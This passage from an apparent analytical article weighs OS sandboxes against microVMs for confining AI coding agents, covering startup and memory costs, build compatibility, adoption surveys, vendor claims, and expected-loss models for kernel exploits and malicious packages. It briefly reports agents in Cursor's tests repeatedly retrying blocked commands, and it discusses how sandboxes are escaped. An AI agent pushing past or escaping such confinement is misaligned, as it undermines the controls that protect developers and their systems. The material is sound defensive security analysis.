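Vendors disagree about how much a virtual machine slows a developer down. The code editor Cursor confines its agent with Seatbelt on macOS. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, says the company rejected virtual machines there because of "unacceptable startup latency and memory overhead". Docker claims that its microVMs start so fast that "there is no tradeoff". Haugland's post gives no measurements, and neither does Docker.

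In the Sandlock paper, Wang and Zheng list approximate startup times for the underlying mechanisms. They measured only Sandlock and ordinary Docker themselves, and Docker took about 44 times as long to start as Sandlock.

| Mechanism | Approximate startup time |
| :- | :- |
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap or the similar Firejail | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without root | 300 ms |

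Other sources give similar figures for Firecracker. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, a review of 14 sandboxes for the security company Pillar Security, put the startup time of E2B, a cloud service that uses Firecracker, at about 150 ms. These figures don't cover everything a coding session needs, such as starting a private copy of Docker and the agent inside the microVM. That takes longer, and Docker's own posts give startup times in seconds.

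Whether the difference matters depends on how often the sandbox starts. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new microVM for each command, at 100 ms each, would add 3 seconds to every minute, while Sandlock would add about 0.2 seconds. But local products such as Docker Sandboxes start one microVM for a whole session, so the developer waits once. NVIDIA also argues in favor of virtualization that its overhead is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

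That comparison works for time but not for memory. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) cites Firecracker's published overhead of less than 5 MB per virtual machine, but this covers only the monitor. The guest also needs memory for its own kernel, its file cache and the compilers and test servers that the agent runs. On a laptop with 16 GB, a guest that takes 8 GB leaves half the memory for the developer's editor and browser. Two agents in separate guests may not fit, whereas two agents in OS sandboxes share whatever memory is free.

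### Builds, files and tools

*The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* compares the same `docker build` on the host and inside a Docker Sandboxes microVM, using the code for its author's blog. The build took 1 minute 44.62 seconds on the host and 1 minute 28.58 seconds in the microVM, a difference the author attributes to normal variation. He concludes that the microVM adds "essentially zero overhead" to the build.

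The test supports a narrower conclusion. He used a Mac, where Docker normally builds Linux images inside a virtual machine, so he was probably comparing one virtual machine with another. The build also ran on the guest's virtual disk, whereas an agent that edits and tests a project in a shared folder has to send many file operations across the boundary to the host. This could noticeably slow down a project with tens of thousands of small files. A better test would install dependencies and run the project's tests in the shared folder, then repeat the work natively under Seatbelt.

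Slower file access is also the main drawback of gVisor, the intermediate option. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, which is negligible when a model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. Sequential file reads became 20 to 40% slower. According to the paper, this is unimportant because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, but a coding agent reads far more files. If a ten-minute build spends a quarter of its time on such reads, gVisor would add 30 to 60 seconds.

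Compatibility problems can cause more trouble than slow file access. A memory library in one of the blogger's packages failed because it was built for 4 KB memory pages, while the sandbox's Linux kernel used 16 KB pages. The site built correctly, but the last step reported an error, so the build appeared to have failed. It took him 30 minutes to find the cause.

Some work can't be done in a Linux guest. Apple's tools for building iPhone apps run only on macOS, so an agent working on such an app needs either an OS sandbox or a full macOS virtual machine, which is much heavier. Access to the graphics processor is another common problem for people who train models or write games. MicroVMs emulate few devices for security, and a developer who gives a guest a physical graphics card usually can't use it on the host.

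### Adding up the cost

Docker lets individuals use Docker Sandboxes without a Docker Desktop license and sells central management to companies. For an individual, the cost is therefore mostly time. Suppose a developer's time is worth $100 an hour, and the first year includes:

- one hour of setup, $100
- one compatibility problem that takes 30 minutes, $50
- 1,000 sessions with a five-second wait each, about $139

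The total is about $289, close to the $300 in the example, but it depends on how often a developer starts a fresh guest and whether they wait for it. Starting one for each of 5,000 small tasks would mean almost seven hours of waiting, worth $694. Startup time adds no cost if it falls during a break the developer would have taken anyway.

Companies also lose monitoring inside the guest, and Anthropic advises other vendors to prepare early for questions about this. Poorer monitoring increases losses from attacks that don't involve the kernel. If a theft from the workspace costs $50,000 and slower detection adds 10%, the extra expected loss at q = 2% is $100 a year, more than the $38 the hypervisor saves at f = 1%.

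Another drawback of a virtual machine is that work stops if it fails to start, as early Cowork users found. Stopping can still be safer than continuing without a sandbox, which is Claude Code's default when its sandbox can't start.

### When friction turns the protection off

The formula assumes that developers always use the protection. If a virtual machine is annoying enough that they bypass it, they may end up less safe than with a sandbox that is easier to use.

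Suppose that hostile code on an unconfined machine costs the full $200,000 and is equally likely to arrive at any time. If q is 2%, working without a sandbox has an expected loss of $4,000 a year. The table compares an OS sandbox that stays on 95% of the time with a virtual machine that the developer uses 80% of the time.

| | Expected loss at f = 1% | Expected loss at f = 20% |
| :- | :- | :- |
| OS sandbox, on 95% of the time | $238 | $960 |
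| Virtual machine, used 80% of the time | $802 | $832 |

At f = 1%, the developer using the virtual machine loses more than three times as much as the one using the OS sandbox, despite the stronger boundary. To match the sandbox, the virtual machine would have to be in use about 94% of the time. At f = 20%, the developer using the virtual machine loses less even with the gaps in use, but the $128 saving doesn't cover the virtual machine's cost.

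Many developers appear to use no sandbox. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents from his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and a university course, and he treats their answers as anecdotal. Respondents complained about difficult installation, sharing files with the sandbox, and having to set up a shell, tools and logins again. Problems with file sharing and repeated setup are especially likely in a virtual machine, because it starts without the developer's environment.

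Haugland reports that a third of requests to Cursor's agent on supported platforms ran in its OS sandbox by February 2026, after a rollout of about three months. So an easy sandbox doesn't guarantee high use, although some users may not have had the feature for long.

An OS sandbox can also cause more friction than a virtual machine. Haugland writes that even basic tests and builds often need unexpected privileges. In Cursor's internal tests, agents kept retrying a blocked command without asking for the access it needed, until the company changed the error messages to show which restriction had blocked it. A virtual machine in which the agent has root would avoid many of these failures. Even so, Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, which need approval for more commands.

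Prasakis developed SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for macOS, to remove some of the barriers his respondents named. In his own comparison, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes had the most of the 23 features he tested for. But he counted a feature even if it was awkward to use, so the scores don't show that developers would leave either product on. A more informative trial would give similar developers one boundary or the other and record how often they turned it off after three months.

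### Gains that need no kernel exploit

A virtual machine has practical benefits even when f is zero, the clearest being a private copy of Docker. An agent that tests a web service may have to build images and start several containers. Sharing the host's copy of Docker would open the escape route described earlier, and running a second copy inside a container generally requires privileges that weaken the container's isolation. In a microVM, the agent controls a copy of Docker that has no connection to the host's containers.

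Root access is useful for similar reasons. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* describes initial unease about running the agent as root in its guest, but concludes that the design is right. The agent can install system packages and change settings without asking for approval, and the consequences stay in the guest unless they pass through the shared workspace.

A developer can also delete a guest and start again instead of searching the laptop for whatever the agent installed. NVIDIA recommends replacing environments on a schedule, such as weekly, because old ones accumulate credentials and code from earlier projects. However, Docker Sandboxes don't share downloaded images, so every new guest has to fetch them again.

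These benefits can justify the virtual machine without any estimate of the risk of kernel exploits. If a private copy of Docker saves half an hour a month, it is worth $600 a year at the same hourly rate, twice the assumed cost of the virtual machine. It also removes a reason to let Docker commands run outside the OS sandbox. These features are worth almost nothing to a developer whose agent never needs Docker or root. That developer can get much of the convenience of easy disposal from a disposable container or a fresh copy of the project.

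A developer can also use a virtual machine for only some tasks. Suppose that 80% of the risk comes from 20% of sessions, such as those that build a stranger's project. At f = 10%, using the guest for every session saves $380 and costs about $289. Using it only for the risky sessions saves $304 and costs about $178, which is a better return. But risky sessions are hard to recognize. ChainDrop arrived in well-known packages during ordinary installations, so a developer who reserved the guest for suspicious code would have installed it outside the guest.

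### What vendors and critics recommend

The sources agree more than the marketing suggests. NVIDIA has less to gain from hypervisor sales than Docker does, though it develops an OS sandbox called OpenShell. It treats virtualization as less urgent than limits on network access and writes. For prompt injection, Cohen and Fogel suggest network isolation and read restrictions, and for untrusted code supplied by users, they suggest a microVM that also detects attempts to break the rules. They add that a microVM containing Amazon credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container with the same ones.

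decodebytes, who promotes the OS sandbox nono, makes much the same argument and ends by recommending both layers "where both apply". Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) also recommends both, and Red Hat sells the virtual machine layer. Its test shows that each layer can stop an attack that gets past the other, but not how common those attacks are or what the second layer costs a developer. A company could accept every result in it and still decide that f is too low.

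Docker comes closest to claiming that everyone should use a microVM. In its April blog post, Docker says the choice involves no tradeoff. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload*, published on the same blog in May, concedes that hypervisor isolation "isn't free". It recommends microVMs only for agents that work without supervision, and accepts hardened containers where a developer reviews each step.

Dividing the cases by whether someone supervises the agent makes sense for mistakes and some prompt injections. It works less well for malicious packages, because reviewing an `npm install` command doesn't reveal an infected package, so q per installation is about the same with or without supervision. Running agents unattended instead changes the number of installations and how long an attack can continue before someone notices.

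Anthropic could give Claude Code a fast OS sandbox because developers can judge most requests for an exception, while Cowork's boundary had to hold without its users' help. Neither choice depends mainly on kernel exploits. Cowork's requirement is a good reason for a boundary that nobody can waive, but a strict OS sandbox could also provide one. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents are easy to use and can do more work, which favors a light sandbox for programmers.

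Cursor has a similar interest in a responsive product. On Windows, however, it runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, which is a virtual machine, because this was much easier than building an equivalent sandbox directly on Windows. The developer therefore already has a second kernel, although WSL2's default access to Windows files removes much of the protection it provides.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about f. Wang and Zheng, whose sandbox relies on the host kernel, treat kernel flaws as out of scope for a developer's workstation. Depthfirst, the security company whose warning Cybernews reports, thinks AI has made such flaws too easy to exploit and recommends moving untrusted work to microVMs. Prasakis built a microVM sandbox but says that comparing its security with Seatbelt's would need a separate study.

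### When the probabilities are unknown

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows its inputs, so any single figure it produces is an unreliable guess. If q, f and L could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a central estimate of $190 a year could be anything from $7 to $5,130.

The developer in the example only needs to know whether f is likely to be above 8%, which takes less information than estimating f itself. No value of f would justify a $300 cost for the solo developer in the table. Even one exploit per hundred hostile programs is enough to justify the isolation for the maintainer whose users' losses count. Uncertainty about f is a serious problem only for people whose break-even value is within the plausible range of f.

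Those people can compare the costs of being wrong. If f turns out to be 1%, someone who bought the hypervisor has wasted $262. If f turns out to be 20%, someone who didn't buy it has given up $460. When those are the only two possibilities, the purchase makes sense if the chance of the higher one is above

262 / (262 + 460) ≈ 36%.

A developer who thinks AI will soon put kernel exploits into ordinary malware would choose hypervisor isolation, while one who expects attackers to keep using stolen credentials would not. Both can be reasonable, because the evidence doesn't yet rule out either view.

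The decision is also easy to reverse. A developer can set up a guest now, use it occasionally, and switch to it fully when investigators find the first malicious package with a working kernel exploit. This avoids most of the overhead of running the guest, but it fails if the developer's own machine is among the first victims. It therefore suits someone who would lose little in an attack better than a company that attackers might target first.

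Treating the formula's inputs as fixed would be misleading. Attackers choose f, and will raise it if enough valuable targets rely on OS sandboxes. A company should therefore recalculate when a new kind of attack appears or when its agents gain access to something more valuable.

### Rare losses that arrive together

A second objection is that expected value is the wrong standard, even if the arithmetic is right. At f = 20%, the example developer has a 0.4% chance each year of losing $200,000 through a kernel exploit. The average loss is $800 a year, but in any given year the developer loses either $200,000 or nothing. Someone who would be ruined by the loss should pay more than $800 a year to avoid it.

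Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each further dollar lost hurts more. For someone with $250,000, a loss of $200,000 leaves one-fifth of that wealth. A small chance of this loss is then as bad as the same chance of losing

$250,000 × ln 5 ≈ $402,000.

This doubles the effective L and cuts the break-even f from about 8% to about 4%. The probabilities still matter for this cautious developer, because at f = 1% the hypervisor would cost about four times what it was worth.

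A company can also lose many machines at once. Suppose 500 developers use the same sandbox and the same kernel, each with that 0.4% yearly chance. If the attacks are independent, the company loses about two machines in an average year, at a cost of $400,000. If they all come from one popular package that infects every machine at once, the company loses nothing in most years and $100 million about once in 250 years. The average yearly loss is the same, but the company can absorb $400,000 a year and might not survive losing $100 million at once. The $100 million assumes that each machine adds a separate loss, so it is an upper limit for a company whose laptops mostly give access to the same systems.

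A hypervisor reduces this risk, but 500 copies of one hypervisor can also fail together. If h is 95% and the failures are perfectly correlated, one attack in 20 still reaches every machine. The catastrophe becomes 20 times rarer, about once in 5,000 years, but no smaller. At $300 a machine, the company pays $150,000 a year and avoids an average annual loss of $380,000, so at this f the hypervisor would be worth buying on expected value alone. At f = 1%, it would avoid an average of only $19,000 a year, and the company would have to value protection against a single huge loss at about eight times its expected value to justify the expense.

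Precaution also applies to losses that don't involve the kernel. If every developer's agent has the same powerful cloud credential, any one of those agents can delete the production database, whichever boundary the company uses. A company can also let a few machines install new package versions first and hold the others back for a day or more, so that a bad release infects fewer machines before researchers find it.
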